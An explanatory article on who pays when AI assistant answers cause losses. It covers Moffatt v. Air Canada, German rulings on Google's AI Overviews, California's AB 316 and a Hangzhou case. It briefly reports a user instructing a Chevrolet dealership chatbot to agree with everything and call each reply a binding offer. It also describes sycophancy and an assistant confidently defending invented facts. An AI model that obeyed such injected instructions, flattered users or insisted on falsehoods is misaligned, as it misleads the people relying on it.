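# Liability and redress for costly mistakes caused by AI assistant advice

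## How an AI answer comes to cost someone, and who might pay

Liability for AI advice concerns who, if anyone, must compensate a person who suffers a loss by acting on a wrong answer from an AI assistant. AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions in ordinary language. They run on language models, which are software trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. So far, courts have mostly handled these losses under older rules about careless statements, broken promises, misleading business practices and defective products, and lawyers disagree about how well those rules fit. Redress is whatever the harmed person obtains, which is usually money but can also be a correction or the honouring of a promise.

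Inland Fireworks, a business in the Australian town of Parkes, New South Wales, wanted to challenge notices under which the state's workplace safety regulator had seized $80,000 worth of its imported fireworks. It asked ChatGPT how to lodge the application with the state's Industrial Relations Commission, and ChatGPT gave an email address that did not exist. The company sent its application there a day before the deadline and received no delivery failure notice. The commission refused to extend the deadline and dismissed the application, according to the Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, a register entry that draws on an ABC News report of December 2026. Commissioner Julian Arndt called the episode "a fairly straightforward demonstration of the risk" of relying on a chatbot without checking. The company now stands to lose the fireworks and to pay more than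 $100,000 for their destruction.

The commissioner was deciding about a late filing. Whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, owes Inland Fireworks anything is a separate and difficult question. The wrong address deprived the company of a hearing, but it might have lost that hearing anyway, so $180,000 is the most it could claim to have lost because of the answer. OpenAI's lawyers would also ask why nobody checked the commission's website. A client whose solicitor makes the same mistake is better placed, at least in England and Wales. A solicitor's client there can use a complaints process, but someone who uses an AI legal tool directly may have none, according to *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, a statement from the regulator, the Legal Services Board.

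Many people could make this kind of mistake. About half of US adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which surveyed 3,488 US adults in June, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one medical purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, a Gallup study by Kemp, found that 18% of Americans who had looked for financial guidance in the past year used AI for it. Three-quarters of Americans had looked for such guidance, so this is roughly one adult in seven. The share was somewhat higher among people under financial stress (21%) than among the financially comfortable (15%),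 so those less able to absorb a loss were more likely to use AI for financial guidance.

In the United Kingdom, one in six people with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot about it, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), a survey of 3,287 people by the law reform charity and the Administrative Fairness Lab. But people can use a chatbot without relying on it blindly. Only 6% of those chatbot users had consulted nothing else, according to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, and Kemp found that at most three in ten Americans have even some confidence in AI as a source of financial guidance. None of these surveys measured how many people lost something by following an answer.

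### The parties

The developer is the company that builds and trains the AI model. The deployer is the business that offers an AI system to its own customers, often using another company's model. The user asks the question. Sometimes there is also an affected third party, who didn't ask the question but is harmed by the answer.

One company can hold two of these positions. OpenAI both trains the model behind ChatGPT and offers the assistant to the public, so Inland Fireworks has a single company from which to seek redress. A shop's support chatbot will more often involve two, the shop and whoever supplied the model. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that most providers of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, also get their models from someone else.

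One view in the economics of law is that the loss should fall on whoever in this chain could have prevented it most cheaply. Gabison and Xian point out that this often favours the user, who may be unable to tell that a system is defective and could not alter it anyway. Providers reply that they cannot foresee every use of their systems and do not want liability they cannot quantify. Contracts can divide the risk between providers and users, but Gabison and Xian say courts and legislators first have to settle who is liable when no contract covers the point.

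The cheapest-avoider test gives different results for different questions. Inland Fireworks could have checked the filing address on an official website in a minute, but someone who asks whether chest pain can wait until Monday has no similar way to check the answer.

A third party had no opportunity to check anything, and agreed to no terms. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing in Ontario over a Google AI search summary that, he alleges, falsely identified him as a sex offender. The suit was still pending in June 2026, when Schneier and Sanders (2026) discussed it in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*

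### Company chatbots and general-purpose assistants

A company chatbot answers questions about a business on that business's own website or support channel. In Utah, homeowner Robert Brown asked his home warranty company's chatbot about a failing air conditioner. The chatbot assured him that a check for $3,000, the maximum under his warranty, was on its way. When no check came, the company admitted that the chatbot had "miscommunicated" but denied that it was legally responsible. It paid after a television station brought in the state consumer protection agency, as ConsumerAffairs' *To err is human, also chatbotful* recounts. No court ruled on whether the company was liable, but a Canadian tribunal ruled in a similar dispute, Moffatt v. Air Canada, over fare information from an airline's chatbot. Thompson (2024) summarises that case in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

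Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, asked ChatGPT whether he needed a visa for Chile. ChatGPT answered that he did not, and he was stranded at an airport and missed the conference he was travelling to, according to *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

The warranty company knew what its own policy said, or could have checked, and it had the power to make the chatbot's answer true by paying the $3,000. OpenAI has no control over Chile's borders or an Australian commission's deadlines, so users of a general-purpose assistant can rarely enforce its answer as a promise and have to seek compensation instead. A business can also test its chatbot against its own price list and refund policy, but nobody can list everything people will ask ChatGPT.

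The United Kingdom's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), says in the notes to *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that general-purpose AI tools are outside its regulation, but that a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. An investment assistant built by a bank would therefore probably be regulated, while a general-purpose chatbot would not, so the same wrong answer about a pension can have different legal consequences depending on which tool the user asked.

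### What people lose

The simplest loss is financial. Two Romanian taxpayers misunderstood what they owed after chatbots gave them incorrect advice, and the tax authorities charged them penalties and interest. The evidence is thin because the OECD's *Romanian Taxpayers Penalized After Relying on AI Chatbot for Tax Advice* (2026) relies on a machine-written summary of press coverage and gives no amounts.

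Other people lose legal rights when a deadline passes or an appeal lapses. An AI answer can also persuade someone that they have a right they do not have. Consumer Protection WA's *How reliable is AI when it comes to consumer law?* (2026) describes a person who dropped a phone off a boat and complained to the Western Australian regulator because AI had wrongly answered that the law entitled them to a replacement. Losses this small are mostly wasted time, and hardly anyone would sue over them.

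A wrong dose can cause bodily injury, and so can an answer that persuades someone to stay at home when they need a hospital. An answer can also harm the person it describes, as MacIsaac alleges. That harm is mainly to reputation, though the person can also lose money if work is cancelled.

Of these losses, courts are most reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, which is loss of money not caused by injury to a person or damage to property. The Romanian penalties are an example. In many countries, someone who carelessly injures another person must normally pay compensation, but someone who carelessly causes only financial loss often doesn't have to, unless the two had a special relationship, such as that of adviser and client. The main negligence provision of the German Civil Code covers a list of interests that includes life, health and property, but not money as such. French law makes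 no general distinction of this kind.

The main reason for the caution is that a careless statement can affect anyone who reads it, while a careless driver can hit only the people on the road. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to let a lender sue a borrower's accountants for negligence in certifying its balance sheet. He warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indefinite time to an indeterminate class".

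AI answers raise that worry again on a larger scale. Schneier and Sanders cite tests in which Google's AI summaries contained mistakes about 10% of the time. They apply that rate to more than five trillion searches a year and estimate 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. That figure is too high because they assume every search produces a summary, and they accept that most of the errors are benign. But even if only a small fraction of the errors led to claims, no court system could hear them all.

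Judges and scholars also argue that one person's lost money is often another's gain, so society loses less than the victim does, and that people who fear a financial loss can bargain over it in advance. The second argument applies much better to a bank dealing with its auditors than to someone clicking "accept" on a chatbot's terms.

### Legal routes to redress

A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving or defamation, that does not depend on any agreement between the parties. The tort closest to bad advice is negligent misrepresentation, in which one person makes a false statement without reasonable care and another suffers a loss by reasonably relying on it. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid causing that loss.

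Contract law enforces what the parties agreed. Brown could point to a warranty. A ChatGPT user also has a contract, OpenAI's terms of service, but OpenAI wrote those terms partly to limit what it owes.

Consumer protection statutes prohibit misleading or unfair business conduct, and public agencies do much of the enforcement. The United States has a federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and all fifty states have similar statutes (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic UDAP*). State attorneys general can sue under the state statutes, and consumers generally can too. Many states also let a consumer who wins recover lawyers' fees, which may decide whether a $3,000 claim is worth bringing, but two states make a consumer who loses pay the other side's fees.

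A claimant who wins usually receives damages, which is money meant to make up for the loss. A court can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Someone wrongly described as a criminal in a search summary may want an injunction more than money. An order to correct the email address would come too late to help Inland Fireworks.

How hard a claim is to win depends a good deal on whether the claimant must prove fault. Under fault-based liability, also called negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Gabison and Xian explain that American courts usually apply strict liability to defective products and negligence to services, and that software resembles both. If an AI answer counts as a service, the claimant must show what the company should have done differently,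 which is hard for someone without inside knowledge of how the model was trained. Treating the answer as a product only partly eases that burden, because a court judging a product's design may compare it with available alternatives, which is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care.

Gabison and Xian think negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit AI agents better as they grow more autonomous. Vicarious liability makes an employer legally responsible for an employee's wrongs. Gabison and Xian cite other scholars who prefer strict liability because the systems are so opaque.

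### Accuracy and honesty

A language model builds its reply piece by piece from patterns in its training text, and it can look things up only if its developer or deployer has connected it to a search tool or a database. Email addresses of public bodies follow a very regular pattern, so a model can produce a convincing one whether or not the real address appeared in that text, and the sentence looks the same either way. A false statement that a model produces as if it were fact is usually called a hallucination. Some writers use "confabulation" when a system fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* draws this distinction, but it makes no difference to a user who relies on the answer.

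Later training can make matters worse. Developers adjust their models partly according to how people rate the answers, and people like agreement. Gabison and Xian list the resulting tendency to agree with users, called sycophancy, among the reasons users struggle to supervise these systems. The JUSTICE researchers raise the same concern about legal problems, where a frightened person may want both reassurance and advice from one conversation. One participant asked a chatbot whether it agreed with their view of a possible medical negligence claim. Many of the tests developers use also reward a guess over an answer of "I don't know".

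Accuracy is how often a model's statements are true, while honesty is saying what one's own information supports, including how uncertain it is, and admitting errors. Suppose a tribunal changed its filing address last month. An assistant with older information gives the previous address, says that its information may be out of date, and recommends checking the tribunal's website. That answer is wrong but honest. Another assistant has no information about the address, so it makes one up from the pattern other tribunals use and presents it as fact. If the address happens to work, the answer is accurate and the user has no complaint. But the assistant had no basis for its confidence, and the next user to ask about a different tribunal may miss a deadline.

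An assistant can avoid that second kind of answer through calibration and abstention. Calibration means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 90% confidence are true about nine times in ten. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. A claim for compensation normally starts from a false statement and a loss, so an honest mistake can lead to a court case but a lucky guess can't.

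## Whether a chatbot's words count as the company's

Before a court can decide whether a false statement was careless, it has to decide whose statement it was. It does this through attribution, the rule that treats words or acts as those of a particular person or company. The rule applied to companies long before chatbots, because a company can only communicate through people, paper or machines. If a shop assistant tells a customer that a heater is safe in a bathroom, the law normally treats that as the shop's own statement.

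A company can be liable for what its chatbot says in two ways. If it is responsible for false information, it owes the customer whatever they lost by being misled. If it is bound by a promise, it has to keep the promise or pay the customer what keeping it would have been worth. Robert Brown, the Utah homeowner whose warranty company's chatbot said $3,000 was on its way, could have argued both, because the statement was untrue and also sounded like a commitment to pay. News reports often confuse the two claims, but they have different requirements and can be worth very different sums.

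For decades, courts have dealt with machines that talk and make contracts. In State Farm v. Bockhorst (1972), a US federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed, and remarked, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, traces a line of such cases on his blog. A judge in British Columbia adopted a passage from Sookman's textbook. According to that passage, a program is a tool of whoever uses it, and the necessary intention lies in "the programming and use of the computer".

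That reasoning fits a language model less well. The insurer's programmers had written the rule that renewed the policy, but nobody at a company writes, or even reads, each answer its chatbot gives. A court that wants to attribute those answers to the company has to rely on something else, such as the company's decision to let customers use the chatbot.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family.

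Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply. According to the chatbot, a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the airline's website, which contradicted the chatbot by ruling out requests made after travel.

Moffatt booked the outward flight that day and the return flight on 16 November, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

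Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the phrase "negligent misrepresentation". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided that this was what the complaint amounted to, and went through the five things a claimant has to prove in Canadian law:

- **A duty of care.** Rivers found one in the ordinary relationship between a service provider and its customer.
- **An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement.** The linked page contradicted the chatbot, and the airline had already admitted the problem.
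- **Negligence in making it.** Rivers found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate".
- **Reasonable reliance.** The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that a customer had no way of knowing that one part of a website was accurate and another was not.
- **A resulting loss.** He accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

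The Civil Resolution Tribunal calculated that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36. An airline agent had quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way by phone. Rivers added taxes and charges to get C$979.48 for both flights, and awarded the difference of C$650.88 as damages. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the order to C$812.02. However, his itemised figures add up to C$1,640.36 for the two tickets and C$969.48 for the two reduced fares, so the damages should have been C$20 higher.

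People often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for more than it decided. The decision binds no court, and an airline employee argued Air Canada's side in writing, without an oral hearing. In a message to fellow private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" and the problem "only rather superficially analyzed".

The decision also doesn't show that the chatbot used generative AI. Air Canada gave no information about how it worked, and Barry Sookman's blog later added that, according to the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, the airline had not built it with AI. A fixed script with one outdated line would explain the facts just as well.

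The most quoted part of the case, the claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, is the tribunal's description of Air Canada's argument. The airline had argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The argument would be just as remarkable if a human had answered Moffatt, because companies are routinely liable for what their employees tell customers.

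### Carelessness inferred from the mistake

Rivers described a fault-based test but hardly explained how Air Canada had failed it. After finding a lack of care, he went straight to why Moffatt did not have to check the other page, which concerns reliance. He did not name anything the airline should have done, such as comparing the chatbot's answers with its fare rules, and had no evidence about how it had tested the chatbot. Barry Sookman's blog makes this criticism and suggests that Air Canada could have defended itself by describing the chatbot's training and testing.

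One could therefore read the decision as imposing strict liability without calling it that. Rivers wrote that Air Canada "is responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that sentence makes no exception for a company that took care but still gave a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is enough to prove carelessness, the company will always lose such a case.

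But the decision also makes sense as a ruling on evidence. A customer can't see how a company built its chatbot, while the company can, so a tribunal may assume that a company that offers no evidence has none that would help it. Rivers reasoned this way about the bereavement fare, accepting Moffatt's figure because Air Canada was best placed to prove the amount and did not. He did not say he was doing the same on the question of care, but this is the better reading. He set out a standard of reasonable care, and the website's contradiction was some evidence of carelessness, since the airline knew the right answer and had published it one click away from the chatbot.

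A company that brings no evidence loses under both strict liability and a fault-based test. The choice between them matters when a company has good records and tested its chatbot thoroughly, but the chatbot still gives a wrong answer once in several thousand conversations. That company has to pay under strict liability but may not have to under a fault-based test.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich and Berlin

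Air Canada had written its own fare rules, so it was natural to treat the chatbot's account of them as the airline's. A search engine that summarises other people's websites is a harder case. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes the older distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company carries whatever its customers say and is not liable for it, while a newspaper is liable for what it prints because it chooses the words and quotations. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with its search results, resemble both because they take material from other sites but present it in newly generated text.

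Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains German law's version of the distinction. A direct interferer violates someone's rights by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer only contributes to someone else's violation. German courts had classed search engines as indirect interferers, so a search engine had to act only after someone notified it of an obvious violation.

Two related publishing companies in Munich asked a court to put Google in the first group. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", and the AI Overviews for those searches began with "Yes". The summaries described the business as known for dubious practices, accused it of luring customers into subscription traps, and advised readers what to do. Google's AI had confused the publishers with other companies.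 The first source it listed, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced a similar text.

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the summaries were Google's own statements. PPC Land, a marketing news site, sorts the court's reasoning into three grounds.

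An ordinary results page shows links and short extracts, but Google's AI summaries answered the question in new wording and with a structure that came from none of the sources. The court added that Google was responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone had influence over its algorithms.

The second ground, which the court stressed most, was fabrication. The summary connected the publishers with the dubious companies, but none of the linked pages did, so the claim could hardly be somebody else's content.

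The third reason was that any other answer would leave a gap in liability. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never said anything about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

Google relied on a 2018 decision of Germany's highest civil court, which had spared search engines from checking pages in advance because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich Regional Court I replied that people can manage well with links alone, and that Google can check its summary against the pages it used, which an ordinary search engine cannot do with a stranger's website. Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared those users to people who read only a newspaper's front page,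 where a self-contained false statement remains actionable even if a reader could have disproved it by reading on. It added that a summary is of little use if everyone has to check every link behind it.

This does not make Google liable in damages for every wrong answer. The official German text, LG München I (2026), includes a clause, missing from the English translation, stating that this kind of injunction does not depend on fault. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Google had been careless, as they would have in an ordinary German negligence claim for compensation. Because the publishers had complained twice, the judges also left open whether Google's duty to check a summary might begin only when someone complains.

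The claimants were the people the summaries described, not users who had lost money by acting on a false answer. Such a user could use the Munich reasoning to show that the statement was Google's, but would still have to prove carelessness, reliance and a kind of loss that German law compensates. Proving that the law compensates the loss is difficult when it is purely financial.

The judgment is also provisional. The translation is headed "Final Judgment", but it only concludes the first stage of proceedings for an interim injunction. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that the ruling was not yet final and that Google would appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reproduces Google's statement, which described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors". There was no sign of an appeal decision by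 early December 2026.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews named its brands while pointing users to cheaper imitations. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the judges considered that Google had no "decisive influence" over the answers and that an average user would see that the AI was gathering information from other sites.

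Lawyers disagree about how far the two rulings conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from a German law firm, finds "markedly different views" of what a search engine does. It prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could lead providers to restrict too much. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), from another law firm, considers the rulings compatible. The Berlin case was about trade marks, and the issue was whether Google had used the perfume brands in its own advertising. Every statement in the summaries in that case also had a link to a search result that supported it.

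The outcomes are compatible because, as SKW Schwarz notes, the Munich summary invented things and the Berlin one did not. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the subject of the complaint, whether perfume or fraud, can't determine if Google has the decisive influence over what its AI writes.

Other German courts have mostly leaned towards the Munich court's view. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false summary, but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the summary was not false. Vetrugno also cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm judgment under unfair-competition law, which may go to Germany's highest civil court. He concludes that the courts "keep arriving at the same place", though his list leaves out Berlin.

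### California's statute and Section 230

California has addressed the separate-entity argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers both developers and deployers. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, shows that the bill's author was thinking of chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm. But the section does not limit "harm" to such cases, so a claim over lost money may well fall within it.

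California's AB 316 bars a company from defending itself by blaming its chatbot, a prohibition that the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted". The claimant must still prove everything else. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), sets out the state's ordinary negligence rule, which has not changed. For example, if a Californian airline's chatbot misled a passenger, the airline could still show that it had tested the chatbot properly.

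Defendants can also still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, which may matter a good deal. They can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but they may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. For a language model, these two arguments are similar, so courts will have to distinguish them case by case.

A company that cannot blame its AI may still claim immunity under federal law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", according to the American magazine Reason. An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Facebook.

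Section 230 immunity should be little help to a company like Air Canada, whose chatbot describes the company's own rules, because no other content provider is involved. It matters much more for AI search summaries and general-purpose assistants, which draw on text by millions of other people. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees with the view in Reason that the law does not protect the company behind a chatbot that generates its own content.

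The main argument for immunity is that a chatbot only "remixes" information that other people supplied. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument fails when the false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that human speech, too, rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, and that this has never excused anyone from libel.

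Few courts have ruled on the point. The closest case is Bouck v. Meta, in which the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped to write unlawful advertisements. In March 2026 the court denied Meta immunity under Section 230 because of that allegation. The ruling came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that it does not bind other courts. In June the same court dismissed the case on a different ground, that federal securities law overrode the claims (Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026).

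Defendants' behaviour is weaker evidence, but it points the same way. In October 2025 an interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a chatbot company facing a lawsuit, had raised several defences but not Section 230. The interviewee took this as a sign that such companies doubt it would work, though a company may leave out a defence for other reasons. By July 2026, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), courts seemed more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity to generative AI, at least when defendants ask for dismissal.

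The hardest case is an assistant that accurately repeats a false claim from a website. The "remix" argument is strongest here because the assistant invented nothing, and the injured person can at least sue the website. An invented claim is easier to attribute to the company, as it was in Munich. If courts follow this reasoning, a hallucination will be legally riskier for a company than a faithful summary of a bad source, even though a user who relies on either may lose the same amount.

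### Binding promises and obvious mistakes

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, and a court judges both by how a reasonable person would have understood the words, regardless of what the company privately intended. Electronic commerce statutes in Ontario and nearly all US states also recognise contracts between a person and an "electronic agent", a program that acts without human review. So a chatbot can bind a company if a reasonable customer would take its words as a serious offer that the company had allowed it to make.

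Zack Giacomelli had a good case that a chatbot's words counted as the company's. In 2026 he asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his 2021 BMW X3, which needed expensive repairs. The dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", texted him, asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it. He did not know that Quinn was a chatbot. A salesperson later phoned to say the offer was an error and the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC News contacted it. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports the dealership's explanation that a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to use the debt as the price.

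Nobody forced the dealership to pay, and no court ruled on whether there was a contract. Giacomelli had made a counteroffer, asking for C$28,000. Quinn allegedly replied that this "sounds reasonable" and proposed that he come in the same day to "lock in" the deal, according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*.

Under the traditional common-law rule, a counteroffer ends the original offer. On a strict view, then, the parties had either agreed on C$28,000 or had no agreement, and the dealership eventually honoured a figure that was no longer on offer. But a lawyer CBC consulted thought it was reasonable for Giacomelli to believe they had an agreement, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to conclude it.

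The dealership's best defence would have been mistake. In English and Canadian law, a customer generally cannot hold a company to an offer if the customer knew, or should have known, that its terms were a mistake. Lawyers call this "snapping up" an offer. In the classic internet example, a website in Singapore advertised laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The Court of Appeal held in 2005 that there was no contract, because the buyers had realised that the price was an error.

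In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, found a chatbot based on ChatGPT on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. He instructed it to agree with whatever the customer said and to add that each reply was a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. The dealership took the chatbot down and did not sell him the car, and he did not sue.

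Bakke would have lost because he had dictated the crucial words himself, and no reasonable person in his position could have believed that the dealership meant them. The low price would not by itself have invalidated the contract, since a dollar can be enough in law. A court in Hangzhou, China, has likewise refused to hold a developer to its chatbot's promise to compensate a user if its answer proved wrong.

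It would be much harder to show that Giacomelli should have noticed a mistake. The offer was about 36% above the salesperson's figure, but used-car prices vary, and an offer that exactly cleared his loan looked deliberate. Even so, he might have lost in California. In Donovan v. RRL Corp. (2001), the state's Supreme Court let a dealer cancel a contract to sell a used Jaguar advertised at $12,000 too low a price, although the buyer didn't know about the error. The dealer had acted in good faith, and the court thought it would be unconscionable to make the dealer bear such a loss. A company that discovers a chatbot's error quickly, before the customer has acted on it, could make a similar argument.

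The chatbot's answer to Moffatt would have passed any of these tests. An airline could sensibly allow grieving passengers 90 days to send in their paperwork, so a customer would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

### What each claim is worth

Damages for a broken promise put the customer where they would have been if the company had kept it, while damages for misinformation put them where they would have been without the false statement. Edelstein, like many reporters, writes that Air Canada had to "honor" a fare rebate, as if the airline had broken a promise. The tribunal awarded damages for misinformation, though the sum makes the confusion understandable.

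If Moffatt had sued on a promise, the loss would have been the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, C$650.88 on the Civil Resolution Tribunal's figures, because a kept promise would have given them the lower fare. For misinformation, the loss depends on what Moffatt would have done with the correct answer. If they had applied for the reduced fare before flying, as the rules required, the loss would again be C$650.88. But the tribunal found that Moffatt would not have made the last-minute trip at full fare. In that case, the loss is the C$1,630.36 they paid, minus the value to them of flying to Ontario after their grandmother's death, which nobody tried to estimate.

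Rivers avoided the difficulty by calculating damages as the price paid minus the market value of the flights, and treating the bereavement fare as that market value. This was generous to Moffatt, since the market price of a last-minute seat is arguably what other passengers pay for it. In effect, Rivers compensated Moffatt as if the airline had broken a promise, although the award was for misinformation.

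Giacomelli's two claims would have differed far more in value. If the dealership was bound to pay C$27,162.79 for a car worth C$20,000, breaking the promise cost him C$7,162.79. If the offer was only misinformation, he lost only some time, because without Quinn's error he would have had the same car, the same debt and the same C$20,000 offer. To claim more, he would have had to show that he acted on the offer before the dealership withdrew it. For example, if he had turned down C$24,000 from another dealer who then bought a different car, the misinformation would have cost him C$4,000.

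## How much care a provider owes over accuracy

A claimant who sues a company for negligence over a false statement must show that the statement counts as the company's own, that the company owed them a duty of care, and that it fell below the standard of care. A duty of care means that the company had to be careful towards that person. The standard of care is how careful it had to be, and courts usually set it by asking what a reasonable person or company would have done in the same position.

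A solicitor who gives a client the wrong filing address has clearly been careless, because a reasonable solicitor would have looked it up. But nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answers before users do, so the company has to take care in advance, when its staff train and test the model, connect it to a search tool, or decide how it should respond when it has little information.

American judges sometimes assess a precaution with a formula that federal judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant who skipped the precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose people ask an assistant where to file legal documents. The assistant makes up the address in 1% of its answers, and 1% of those made-up addresses cost somebody $10,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 × $10,000, or $1 per question.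 Paying someone $5 to check each answer would cost more than it could save, so reasonable care does not require it. An automatic lookup on the court's website might cost ten cents and prevent 90% of the losses, so a provider that left it out would be careless.

Even with the lookup, ten people in every million would lose $10,000 each and get no compensation under a fault-based test. Real providers also face a harder calculation, because they rarely know how often their assistant is wrong on a given subject or what its mistakes cost.

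### The Hangzhou case

In June 2025 a Chinese man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose assistant about a college, for a sibling's application, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the assistant insisted that it was right and replied, in City News Service's translation, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,400). It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes. It conceded the error only after he supplied information from the college's website. On 25 July he sued the assistant's developer in that court for 9,999 yuan.

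The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The ruling probably dates from December 2025, because the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had taken effect. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, and lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) give that month, but Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, gives January 2026. The court had not published the full judgment by February 2026, so outsiders have to rely on its announcement and on press reports.

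The most detailed of these, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), published by 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in the court's province, gives four reasons why the promise did not bind the developer. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't make a promise itself or act as anyone's agent or messenger. The developer had not used the model to communicate an intention to pay. Liang had no good reason, under ordinary business practice, to trust a randomly generated promise. The developer had also never indicated that it would stand by whatever the model produced.

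Even on this reasoning, the chatbot's offer to Zack Giacomelli might have bound BMW Toronto, because the dealership used the chatbot to communicate offers.

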